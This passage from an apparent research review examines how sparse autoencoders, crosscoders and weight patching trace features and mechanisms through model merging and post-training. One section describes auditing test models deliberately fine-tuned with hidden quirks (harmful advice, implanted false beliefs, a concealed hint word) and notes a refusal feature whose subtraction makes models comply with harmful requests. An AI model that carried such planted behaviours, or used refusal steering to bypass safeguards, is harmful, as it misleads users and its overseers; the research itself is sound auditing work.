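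The totals are harder to trust. The 1,210 matched features are only 7.4% of the merged model's dictionary. By the paper's definition, the other 15,174 features emerged during a step that involved no training. Averaging can create features that neither parent had, for example by connecting components from different parents, but it would be surprising if it had created more than nine-tenths of the merged model's features when that model still predicts both kinds of text better than the base model does. The fine-tuning totals have the same problem, because only 959 of the base model's features persisted into either fine-tuned model. The matching probably misses many features that survived. If merging dilutes a feature so that its correlation falls from 85% to 75%, the method records one feature disappearing and another emerging.

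### How often two SAEs disagree about one model

An SAE starts with random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the two directions that read the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the two that write it did too. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

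Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear, accurate explanations, so an SAE can lack an interpretable feature by chance.

Some of the 729 features that seemed to emerge in fine-tuning may have been inherited, because a feature that the base model's SAE missed would look new when the SAE on a fine-tuned model found it. Suppose the base model's SAE finds a share p of the inherited features that show up in both a parent and the merge. The 481 features traced to the base model are then a share p of all such features, and the other 481(1 − p)/p look new.

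| Share of inherited features that the base model's SAE finds | Inherited features that look new | Features that really emerged in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 729 |
| 80% | 120 | 609 |
| 60% | 321 | 408 |
| 40% | 722 | 7 |

At 40%, which is close to the Pythia figure, fine-tuning would have created almost no features.

Seed differences alone probably don't have such a large effect here. Horn and Elliott used an older kind of SAE, which keeps most features inactive through an L1 penalty on their total activation. Many newer SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree more when they use the L1 penalty than when they use TopK.

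Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features recur across dictionaries of the same size as Horn and Elliott's. They trained many SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights, and called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. In their main TopK set-up, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. With the L1 penalty, 76% to 81% were stable and fewer than 1% unstable. Stable features are also active more often, and the model's predictions depend on them more. A feature that already appears in two dictionaries, one for a parent and one for the merge, is therefore likely to be stable, so it is less likely to be missing from the base model's SAE by chance.

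But other differences could have made Horn and Elliott's SAEs agree less than these figures suggest. They trained each SAE on 15 million tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues normally used a billion and found that the share of stable features grew with training. More seriously, they trained each SAE on the kinds of text its own model had trained on. The base model's SAE was trained on English and Python, while the Lua model's SAE was trained on Lua as well. If the base model already had a feature that was active mainly on Lua code, its SAE probably wouldn't have learned it, and the feature would seem to have emerged in fine-tuning. Retraining with another seed wouldn't correct this error, because the error would be in the same direction with every seed.

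The main control missing from the study is a second SAE trained on the same model and data with a different seed. If 80% of the features in two such dictionaries passed the correlation test, the 7.4% in the merge would be strong evidence of real change. If only 10% passed, the apparent loss would be mostly noise. Training all four SAEs on the same mixture of text would remove the difference in data. Horn and Elliott's 2024 preprint reports neither control. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several models at once, so there are no separate dictionaries to match, but it has artefacts of its own.

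These controls are needed even when a feature's explanation scores well. Horn and Elliott had GPT-4 Turbo explain the features and tested how well each explanation predicted the feature's activity. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, some features still scored high on a similar test, although few of them recurred with another seed.

Comparing groups of features may be better than comparing single ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently. A researcher could therefore ask whether a whole region survives a merge even when individual features have no match.

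Even with every control in place, the study would be weak evidence about the merges in chat models. Its models have one layer, so they can't contain circuits that span several. Both parents learned only to predict ordinary text, without instruction tuning or RL. They were also poorly matched, since the merge lost a fifth of each parent's accuracy, while averaging the weights of Limite 1B's three parents produced a model that outscored all of them on mathematics. Features may survive better in merges like Limite 1B's.

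### Linguistic probes on larger merges

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged models with 7 billion weights. They combined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Instruct model with two relatives that had been adapted by further pre-training, one to code and one to mathematics, so these are across-stage merges. They compared five methods: plain averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES, which drops a random part of each task vector and scales up the rest before applying TIES.

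They measured each model's behaviour with standard benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and general knowledge. To study its internals, they trained more than 160 probes to read linguistic properties from the last layer's activations. Some probes tested morphology (the structure of words) and syntax (the structure of sentences), and others tested meaning, reasoning and the links between sentences.

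The merged models scored between their parents on most benchmarks and matched neither parent on a set of hard mathematics problems. But their probe scores for morphology and syntax could exceed both parents' scores. This effect was strongest when the Instruct model was merged with the mathematics model, where nearly every merging method produced it. Across the models, benchmark scores and probe scores were only weakly related. The highest correlations were for morphology and syntax, ranging from 0.14 to 0.33. Even at 0.33, one score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

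A probe score above both parents' scores is hard to attribute, because neither parent alone can account for it. A simple return towards the base model doesn't explain it either, since the base model encoded less of this information than its descendants. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that merging combines complementary knowledge from the two parents. Alternatively, both parents may have had the information, and averaging may have made it easier for a linear classifier to read. The probes can't separate these explanations because they covered only the last layer. They also don't show whether the model uses the information, and the weak link with benchmark scores gives some reason to doubt that it does.

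The merging method affected both measurements. SLERP and plain averaging generally did better than TIES and DARE-TIES, which often scored below both parents on the benchmarks. But for Ren and colleagues' separately trained specialists, TIES lost less than plain averaging. This disagreement is consistent with *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), which predicts how well two models will merge from measurable properties of the pair, and warns that the same property can help under one merging method and hurt under another. A finding about what survives SLERP may therefore not hold for TIES.

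### Translation models that share neurons but merge badly

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, studied a case where merging fails badly. They fine-tuned eight copies of a Qwen2.5 Instruct model with 3 billion weights for translation, each on about 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. Four copies translated from Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu into English, and four translated from English into one of those languages. All eight come from supervised fine-tuning, so merging them is a within-stage merge.

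The researchers merged each group of four using task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SCE. SCE sets each parent's share layer by layer according to how much that parent's weights changed. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Worst of the four merges | 21.4 | 0.3 |
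| Best of the four merges | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| Specialists, each on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |

The merged model keeps much of what its parents learned when they all translate into English, but almost nothing when each translates into a different language. A model of this size can learn several target languages at once, since one trained jointly on all four directions from English scored 11.2.

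The parents' internals explain part of this. Gain and colleagues first compared how often each MLP neuron was active in different specialists. In the middle and upper layers, the cosine similarity between these activity patterns was typically above 0.98. From this measure alone, one would conclude that the specialists work in almost the same way and should merge easily.

A second measurement, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gave very different results. It compares which inputs two models represent as similar, with 1 meaning full agreement. Between specialists that translate from English, CKA at the final layer was above 0.95 on the English sentence but averaged between 0.10 and 0.25 on the translation. Between specialists that translate into English, it averaged between 0.78 and 0.89 on the translation. So two parents can use the same neurons at the same rates and still arrange their representations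 in incompatible ways. Likewise, an SFT parent and an RL parent that use the same neurons for refusal don't necessarily share a refusal circuit.

Gain and colleagues conclude that merging suppresses language-specific features, especially in the upper layers. This is an inference, because they measured neuron counts and CKA scores in the starting model and the specialists, not in the merges. For direct evidence from the merges, they replaced the last layers of the best merge for translation from English with those of the specialist for the target language. They scored the results with chrF, which counts overlapping character sequences.

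| Layers replaced in the merge | Average chrF |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7 |
| Last one | 26.7 |
| Last three | 32.9 |
| Last five | 36.4 |
| Five others, chosen at random | 25.0 |
| Full specialists, for comparison | 51.6 |

The swap works like activation patching, but with weights instead of activations. It shows that the last layers matter much more than the others, but replacing five of them recovers only 45% of the gap between the merge and the specialists. The rest of the damage lies in earlier layers, or in a mismatch between the merged layers and the specialist layers above them. The experiment also can't show that a given feature was lost in the merge, because replacing a layer changes everything else in it too. Counting language-specific neurons in the merged models, as the researchers did in the parents, would test the claim more directly.

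The failure also depends on what the starting model could already do. Gain and colleagues repeated the experiment for translation from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the starting model handled much better, with an average BLEU score of 19.4. The best merge scored 20.9 and the specialists averaged 24.8. The merge still lost most of the gains from fine-tuning, but it no longer collapsed. This fits the idea that averaging does less harm to mechanisms that existed before the parents separated than to ones that each parent learned separately.

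### Sparse dictionaries of weight changes

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, applied SAEs to task vectors rather than to activations, as is usual, hoping to separate what each parent had learned before merging. If this worked, it would be very useful for tracing, because a researcher could list the contributions in each parent's weights and look for them in the merge.

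Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights on separate tasks, including mathematics, code and instruction following. From 197 groups of weights, they selected the 16 that seemed to matter most for the tasks and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the weight changes in each group. The SAE encodes each change using only 32 active entries. The researchers averaged two parents' codes where they were similar, added them elsewhere, and converted the result back into weights. With three 7B parents, the merged model's average score across the tasks was 68.5, compared with 67.7 for task arithmetic, the best of the existing methods they tried. With four smaller parents, the average was 36.5, compared with 33.7 for the best alternative.

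As evidence of separation, Zhang and colleagues report that the overlap between parents fell from 0.337 in the raw task vectors to 0.098 in the codes. But codes with a smaller fraction of active entries overlap less by chance, whatever they represent. The paper's settings imply that the SAE reads 96 weight changes at a time and produces codes with 32 of 384 entries active. Two random codes would then have an overlap of about 0.083. If the raw figure counts the 32 largest of the 96 weight changes, chance would give 0.333. Both reported values are close to these chance levels, so the drop may come entirely from the larger dictionary.

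The scores also provide little evidence that the learned dictionary improves the merges, though the method may well produce good ones. When the researchers replaced the SAE with a random projection, which learns nothing from the parents, the average score fell only from 31.56 to 31.01. In repeated runs with what appear to be the same SAE settings, the average had a standard deviation of 0.99, nearly twice that difference.

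Tracing also requires connecting the code to the model's behaviour, because each entry in this dictionary is a recurring pattern in weight changes, not in activations. Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument linking weight changes to activations, which assumes that fine-tuning has an approximately linear effect on activations. The overlap figures and benchmark scores do not test whether any entry corresponds to a feature such as the one for harmful requests.

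### No circuit followed through a merge

No published study seems to follow a circuit from a known post-training stage through a merge. None of the studies above compares parents that differ only in whether they went through DPO or RL, or measures how often averaging combines parts from different parents into a working circuit.

*CASS* (2026) is a merging method that uses each component's contribution to a task to identify the attention heads and neurons that specialize in it, then uses these to guide the merge. Circuits are built from these parts, so this level of analysis is more useful for tracing mechanisms than whole layers or benchmark scores. But CASS is designed to produce better merges, and it links components to tasks, which doesn't show which training stage produced them.

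Following a circuit from an SFT parent into the merge would also require a reliable way to recognize it in both models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, are consistent for a given task but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks. Finding the same large components in the parent and the merge would therefore be weak evidence that a particular circuit survived. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent, so a mismatch between parent and merge wouldn't prove that the circuit had changed. As with SAE features, a researcher would first have to measure how well two searches for the same circuit agree within a single model.

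## What the released base and chat checkpoints can show

Without the parent models that were merged into Llama 3 or Gemma 2, a researcher has only a base model and a chat model at each size. All fine-tuning and post-training merging happened between those two checkpoints. Comparing them can show what post-training changed, and sometimes which weights are responsible for the change, but not at which stage it happened.

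### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so there is no need to match features between separate SAEs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works and where it fails.

The crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text, at the same layer. From the two together, it calculates a single strength f_j for each feature j. Each feature also has two directions, d_j,base and d_j,chat, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two models' activations:

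h_base ≈ b_base + f_1 d_1,base + f_2 d_2,base + …

h_chat ≈ b_chat + f_1 d_1,chat + f_2 d_2,chat + …

Here h is a model's activations and b is a constant. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

R_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)]

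R_j is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if R_j is at least 0.9, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call a feature shared if R_j is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Two ways a shared feature can look new

The original crosscoder keeps most features inactive with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature its strength times the combined length of its two directions:

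f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too. The first artefact, complete shrinkage, can occur when a feature is weaker in the base model, because removing its base direction may reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. For example, suppose a crosscoder is trained with squared error and a penalty of 0.6 per unit of length, and a feature with a strength of 1 has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The lengths that minimise the loss are then 0.7 and 0. The feature looks absent from the base model, and its contribution there becomes part of the reconstruction error.

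The second artefact is latent decoupling (a latent is a dictionary entry). Suppose both models have a feature whose direction has length 1, and it is active with strength 3. One shared entry incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead learn a separate entry for each model, with a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Because the penalties are equal, they don't favour the shared entry, and a researcher who finds the separate entries will count one of them as new in the chat model.

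In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two directions were active mainly in different contexts. Post-training seems to have changed when the model uses these directions, but not the directions themselves.

One remedy is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a feature's directions, so it puts little pressure on weak base directions to shrink to zero. It also discourages twin features, because a pair counts twice toward the limit where a shared feature would count once.

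The other remedy is latent scaling. The researcher finds the multiple β of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. Latent scaling detects shrinkage when applied to the reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

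### What the comparison found in Gemma 2 and Llama 3

Minder and colleagues worked mainly on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26, with a dictionary of 73,728 features. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two pairs in which the starting model was already fine-tuned. In the table, a chat-only feature counts as false if its ratio in the scaling check was above 0.6.

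| Models compared | Chat-only with L1 | False | Chat-only with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

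In the last two rows, "chat-only" means found only in the later model. An L1 crosscoder would have supported hundreds of false claims about what medical training added.

The BatchTopK counts depend on the cut-off, so they aren't totals of what post-training added either. BatchTopK finds 301 features in Gemma 2 with a scaling ratio below 0.2, and L1 finds 13. Neither threshold falls at a natural gap, so a paper that reports "134 new features" should also give the rule used to count them.

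Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on stereotypes, and does so strongly on a complaint about French people but not on a question about building a bomb. Others activate on false statements by the user or on questions about the model's own feelings.

The features also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of selected features, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 features with the highest R_j and added either the top or the bottom half. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered.

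The dictionary misses a good deal, though. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap at the start of a reply but only 59% over the whole reply, where the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. A mechanism missing from the crosscoder may therefore still be in the model. This matters most for the reasoning model in the last row, whose two checkpoints come from before and after RL. Finding no RL-only features fits the view that RL mostly amplifies what is already there, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one layer of a small model.

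### Why Gemma 2's chat-specific features have no stage

A feature that is really absent from Gemma 2's base model but present in its chat model can be attributed to post-training as a whole, however Google did the merging. The crosscoder comparison can't show whether SFT, RL or the merging introduced it.

SFT or RL could have produced the feature for harmful instructions, or averaging could have combined it from parts in different parent models, as in the example with merged weights of (1, 1). The crosscoder receives the same activations in each case.

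The text on which a feature is active doesn't show whether the feature came from SFT or RL either. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 are active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's or a model's turn begins and ends. SFT introduces this chat format, but *Gemma 2* reports that the RL phase used the same prompts, so the model was trained on the format in both phases.

Merging can also change which features count as chat-only. Suppose a feature's direction has a length of 1 in the base model, one parent's training raises it to 12, and the other parents leave it at 1. If averaging the weights simply averages these lengths, the feature's score falls as the number of parents grows:

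| Model compared with the base | Length in that model | R_j | Chat-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one parent | 12 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Average of two parents | 6.5 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Average of three parents | 4.67 | 0.89 | No |

Comparing the base and chat checkpoints can miss a feature that one training run clearly strengthened, so failing to find the feature is weak evidence that the run had no effect.

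Even without merging, a crosscoder can't tell a new feature from an old one that is now active in different situations, as Minder and colleagues point out. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) use a design that helps tell the two apart. They find features for spatial relations in PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images, and test each one by removing its direction throughout the network. They then repeat the removal on an earlier public checkpoint from before instruction tuning. If the earlier model also gets worse, it was already using that direction.

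The same test would work on refusal, because the Llama 3.1 8B base model already refuses some harmful prompts. If removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model stopped those refusals, post-training can't have built the whole mechanism. If the refusals continued, the base model probably refuses in some other way.

Batra and colleagues also avoid matching two dictionaries. They start the later model's SAE from the earlier model's SAE, so that each feature keeps its place, and look for features whose directions have rotated. But their rule selects from the 25% of features that rotated most, a group that exists however little the features rotated. A useful control would be to continue training the first SAE on the earlier model and measure how far its directions rotate when the model hasn't changed.

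### Finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning

An ordinary crosscoder can miss a small change that has a large effect on behaviour, because its training rewards features that explain a lot of activity. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method to look for such changes. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the two models, and use only those features to predict the difference in activations. If a and b are the activations before and after fine-tuning, the training adds the penalty

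‖(b − a) − (W_after − W_before) z‖²

where z holds the strengths of the reserved features, and the two W matrices hold their directions in each model. The shared features can't help with this prediction, so they can't absorb the difference. The researchers also have each model write answers to general prompts, then run all the answers through both models, because the places where the models write differently are likely to reveal what fine-tuning changed.

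They tried it on ten test models, each fine-tuned to have a known quirk:

- Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Three of these started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three from Qwen2.5 7B.
- Two Llama models believed a false fact, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One Gemma 2 9B model hinted at the word "gold" without saying it.
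- One Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three reserved features whose directions had grown most relative to the starting model. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated it most also matched that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and an earlier variant with designated shared features succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four when set to 400 active features, and on four or five when set to 200 (the paper gives both figures).

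The researchers knew which quirk to look for, so they also gave the evidence to a language model that had not been told. It identified the subject of training about as well as an established method in which an agent repeatedly questions the trained model. The main exception was the preference for cats, where the agent did better.

Before any narrow fine-tuning, the starting model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. It agreed when the researchers added the cake feature's direction to its activations. The model's later layers could already respond to this direction, so fine-tuning may have mainly made it active more often. The models trained on harmful advice also had a feature that controls refusal in general. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A changed refusal feature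 is therefore poor evidence that the developer trained on refusals.

To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No feature stood out, and all the length ratios were between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This test is easy to pass because identical copies don't differ. Comparing two runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds would be a harder test, and more relevant to merging, since the parent models often differ in that way.

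The success on ten test models doesn't carry over to the stages of a merged chat model, because each test model came from one fine-tuning run with a public starting checkpoint. Any merges that Meta made in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct happened before that run, so both models in the comparison share them, and they can't explain a difference between the two. A merge is a confound only if it happened between the two checkpoints being compared. Someone who fine-tunes a public chat model can therefore attribute a change to that fine-tuning without knowing the chat model's history.

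### Copying weights from the chat model into the base model

Crosscoders compare activations, so a feature may show up at a layer far from the weights that post-training changed. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for those weights directly. It studies instructions such as writing the whole answer in capitals, which chat models follow much more reliably than base models. The model labeled "sft" in the paper is the released chat model after all its post-training, not a checkpoint from the SFT stage.

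A long answer has no single token to check, so the researchers first look for an internal sign that the model represents the instruction. They run the chat model on pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and average the difference in activations at a chosen token. They repeat this at many layers and keep the vector v that, when added to the base model's activations, best makes that model follow the instruction. For a model M and a prompt x, the signal F(M, x) measures how closely M's activations at that point align with v.

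The test itself has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the chat model on the same prompt and record the gap, F(chat, x) − F(base, x).
2. Choose one component, either an attention head or a single neuron in an MLP layer.
3. Copy that component's weights from the chat model into the base model and leave everything else unchanged. For a head, these are the query and output weights. For a neuron, they are all the weights that activate it and the weights through which it writes its output.
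4. Run the patched base model on the prompt and measure how much of the gap has closed.

The component's score is the average over prompts of

[F(patched, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(chat, x) − F(base, x)]

A score of 0 means the copied weights had no effect, and a score of 1 means they restored the whole signal. If the signal is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the chat model and 0.3 after patching, the score is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

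Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours on a 3-billion-weight Llama model and about 20 days on a 13-billion-weight model. Sun and colleagues therefore also estimate the scores from gradients, which takes 6 seconds on the smaller model and 28 seconds on the larger one. The estimate is good enough for a first search but not for a final claim, because it recovered about 80% of the full test's 1,000 highest-ranked neurons on the smaller model and 49% on the larger one.

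### What Weight Patching found

Sun and colleagues tested three pairs of Llama models on six kinds of instruction. Activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching pointed more to neurons in early layers. In the capital-letters example, disabling a few of the important heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

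They conclude that early neurons carry much of the change from post-training, middle heads collect and pass on the signal, and later neurons turn it into text. They also traced the important heads' inputs back to neurons in earlier layers. Weight Patching had picked out about 35% of these neurons on average, and 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. This overlap supports the account but leaves it incomplete.

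The result also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding about caving to hints, that a head can be essential to a behaviour even if post-training changed it in ways that hardly matter. The main advantage of Weight Patching for tracing a mechanism is that it separates the components a behaviour uses from those whose own changes help produce it.

The choice of instructions limits the findings. Sun and colleagues kept only the six instructions in the test set for which they could extract a reliable vector. The early neurons also differed between instructions, and restoring the neurons found for one instruction usually helped that instruction most.

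### Why the location of a change doesn't date it

The weights that the method copies already combine everything that happened between the base and chat models. Suppose the chat model is a merge with shares λ_1, λ_2 and so on. The patched component c then has the weights

θ_base(c) + λ_1 τ_1(c) + λ_2 τ_2(c) + …

where τ_1(c) is the part of the first parent's task vector that covers the component, measured from the base model. Weight Patching measures the effect of the whole sum. A neuron with a score of 0.2 could owe it to one parent's large change or to small changes in every parent. Even in a chat model with no merges, SFT could have made half of a neuron's change and RL the other half. To separate the terms, a researcher needs the parents or the intermediate checkpoints.

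Copying one component at a time can also miss a connection that post-training built from nothing. If the writing and reading weights are both 0 in the base model and both 1 in the chat model, copying only one leaves the connection's strength at 0, while copying both restores it. Sun and colleagues saw something similar among the early neurons, where disabling a fairly small group caused a sudden collapse although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scores for single components should therefore be reported with a test of the whole group.

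They also used their scores to build merges. One combined a coding model with an instruction-following model, giving each parent more weight in the components where it scored higher. The parents got 23.55% and 35.51% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while the merged model got 53.97%. Someone with only the base model and this merge could use Weight Patching to find components that matter for following instructions, but neither parent's own ability would explain how well the merge follows them.

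### Substituting a model with public stages

Tulu 3 is the obvious substitute for Llama 3.1 when studying the stages for which Llama's checkpoints are missing. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 3 from Meta's base model and published a checkpoint from the end of each post-training stage (SFT, DPO and RL). A researcher can look for a mechanism in each checkpoint and see at which stage it first appears or changes most.

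Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used the 8-billion-weight version in this way in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained a reward model from each checkpoint on the same kind of preference data, then tested how often it preferred the better of two answers. They did the same with Meta's Instruct model and with Hermes 3, another model trained from the same base with SFT and DPO. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

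| Starting checkpoint | Overall | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | 79.1 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 | 74.0 |

Within Tulu 3, the comparison supports a claim about training stages. SFT made the checkpoint a much better starting point for a reward model, and the later stages then lowered the reward model's performance by 3% to 5%.

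For Meta's model, the scores show only the total effect of post-training. SFT could have raised the score above its final value before DPO lowered it, or SFT could have raised it less and DPO left it unchanged. Meta's checkpoint averaging could also have raised or lowered the score. The Tulu 3 results make the first possibility plausible, but they can't show that it happened in Meta's model.

Hermes 3 shows why the substitute can mislead. It started from the same base as Tulu 3 and went through two of the same kinds of training, but it scored lower than the base model on reasoning questions, while Tulu 3's score rose after SFT. The models' internals can also differ. Tulu 3's SFT model and Meta's Instruct model responded very differently to the base model's refusal direction.

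A substitute therefore shows that a stage can produce a mechanism from this base model, which is useful to know, especially if someone has argued that it can't. The evidence that the same stage produced the mechanism in Meta's model is stronger if the result holds under several training recipes, and stronger still if the mechanism has the same structure in the substitute and in Meta's model. Even then, the mechanism in Meta's model could have come from a different stage.

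The substitute needs its own lineage graph too, because an open release can contain merges, as Olmo 3 from the same institute does.

### Recovering the training data from the weights

The other workaround is to infer the training data from the weights. For instance, knowing how much of a chat model's data consisted of refusals might help explain its refusal mechanism. In *WARP: Weight-Space Analysis for Recovering Training Data Portfolios*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose a method for estimating such proportions from the weights. Their method is unrelated to the alignment method, also called WARP, that the Gemma 2 report cites.

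The method needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and labelled examples of each kind of data that might have gone into training. It starts by drawing a line between the two models' weights and placing 15 artificial checkpoints along it:

θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_base + α_t θ_tuned

where α_t increases from near 0 to near 1. At each point, the researchers calculate how training on each example would move the weights, and measure how far that movement goes towards the fine-tuned model. Kinds of data that made up more of the training should point more strongly in that direction. A small network, trained on other fine-tuned models with known data, converts these measurements into estimated proportions.

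Huang and colleagues tested the method on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small and fairly old language models. They fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures from each of four datasets, using 5,000 examples at a time. The table gives the average error in each estimated proportion, in percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal proportions | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Detecting which individual examples the model trained on | 6.3 | 14.1 |
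| Their best version | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The method works well on BERT but less well on GPT-2, where its error is only about a third lower than that of an equal guess.

The paper doesn't test the method on merged models. It uses merging only to make the artificial checkpoints, and every model whose data it recovers comes from a single fine-tuning run. It also leaves open whether the method works for models trained in several stages with different objectives.

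The training mixture of a merged chat model is probably hard to estimate. If one parent trained mostly on code and another mostly on conversation, no single mixture produced their average, and the parent that moved furthest from the base model could dominate the estimate. DPO and RL also don't imitate their examples as SFT does, so the direction in which an SFT example would push the weights may be little evidence of what those stages did. For Gemma 2, even a perfect estimate of the prompt proportions wouldn't separate SFT from RL, because both used the same prompts.

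The point at which a circuit appears along the line of artificial checkpoints also doesn't show when it formed in training. Every weight changes at a steady rate along a straight line, so changes from SFT and RL grow together. A circuit may appear early only because a small change is enough to activate it. The method doesn't depend on recovering the real training path, since its best version had lower errors with artificial checkpoints than the same approach had with real ones saved during training.

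### Claims that two checkpoints can support

The table covers a chat model whose developer released only that model and its base model. When outsiders lack the evidence for a claim, the last column gives the closest wording they can defend.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that doesn't overreach |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model has a feature that the base model lacks | A BatchTopK crosscoder, latent scaling, and prompts that both models can handle | "At this layer and on these texts, we found the feature in the chat model but not in the base model." |
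| Post-training produced the feature | The evidence above, and a lineage in which every parent descends from the base model | "The feature arose during post-training, which includes any merging." |
| Post-training created the mechanism from nothing | Steering and removal tests in the base model as well | "We found no sign that the base model uses this mechanism." |
| Post-training added no new features | Several layers, and a check of what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct | "This crosscoder found no features specific to the chat model." |
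| Post-training changed the behaviour through these neurons | Exact Weight Patching, on the whole group as well as on single neurons | "Copying these neurons' weights into the base model restores this share of the signal." |
| SFT can produce the mechanism | Checkpoints from before and after SFT in a substitute, preferably under several recipes | "SFT produced this mechanism in Tulu 3, which has the same base model." |
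| SFT produced the mechanism in this model | The developer's own SFT checkpoints, with tests that use the parents of each merge | "SFT is one possible source. The released checkpoints can't separate it from later training or merging." |
| RL left the mechanism unchanged | The same model from before and after RL, with no merge in between | "The mechanism is present in the released model, which went through RL." |
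| Refusal examples in the data caused the mechanism | Training runs with and without those examples | "The developer reports using refusal examples, which makes them a plausible cause." |
| A later fine-tune changed the mechanism | The public chat model and the fine-tuned model, with no merge in between | "This fine-tuning changed the mechanism, whatever the chat model's earlier history." |

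## Testing an attribution when the parents are available

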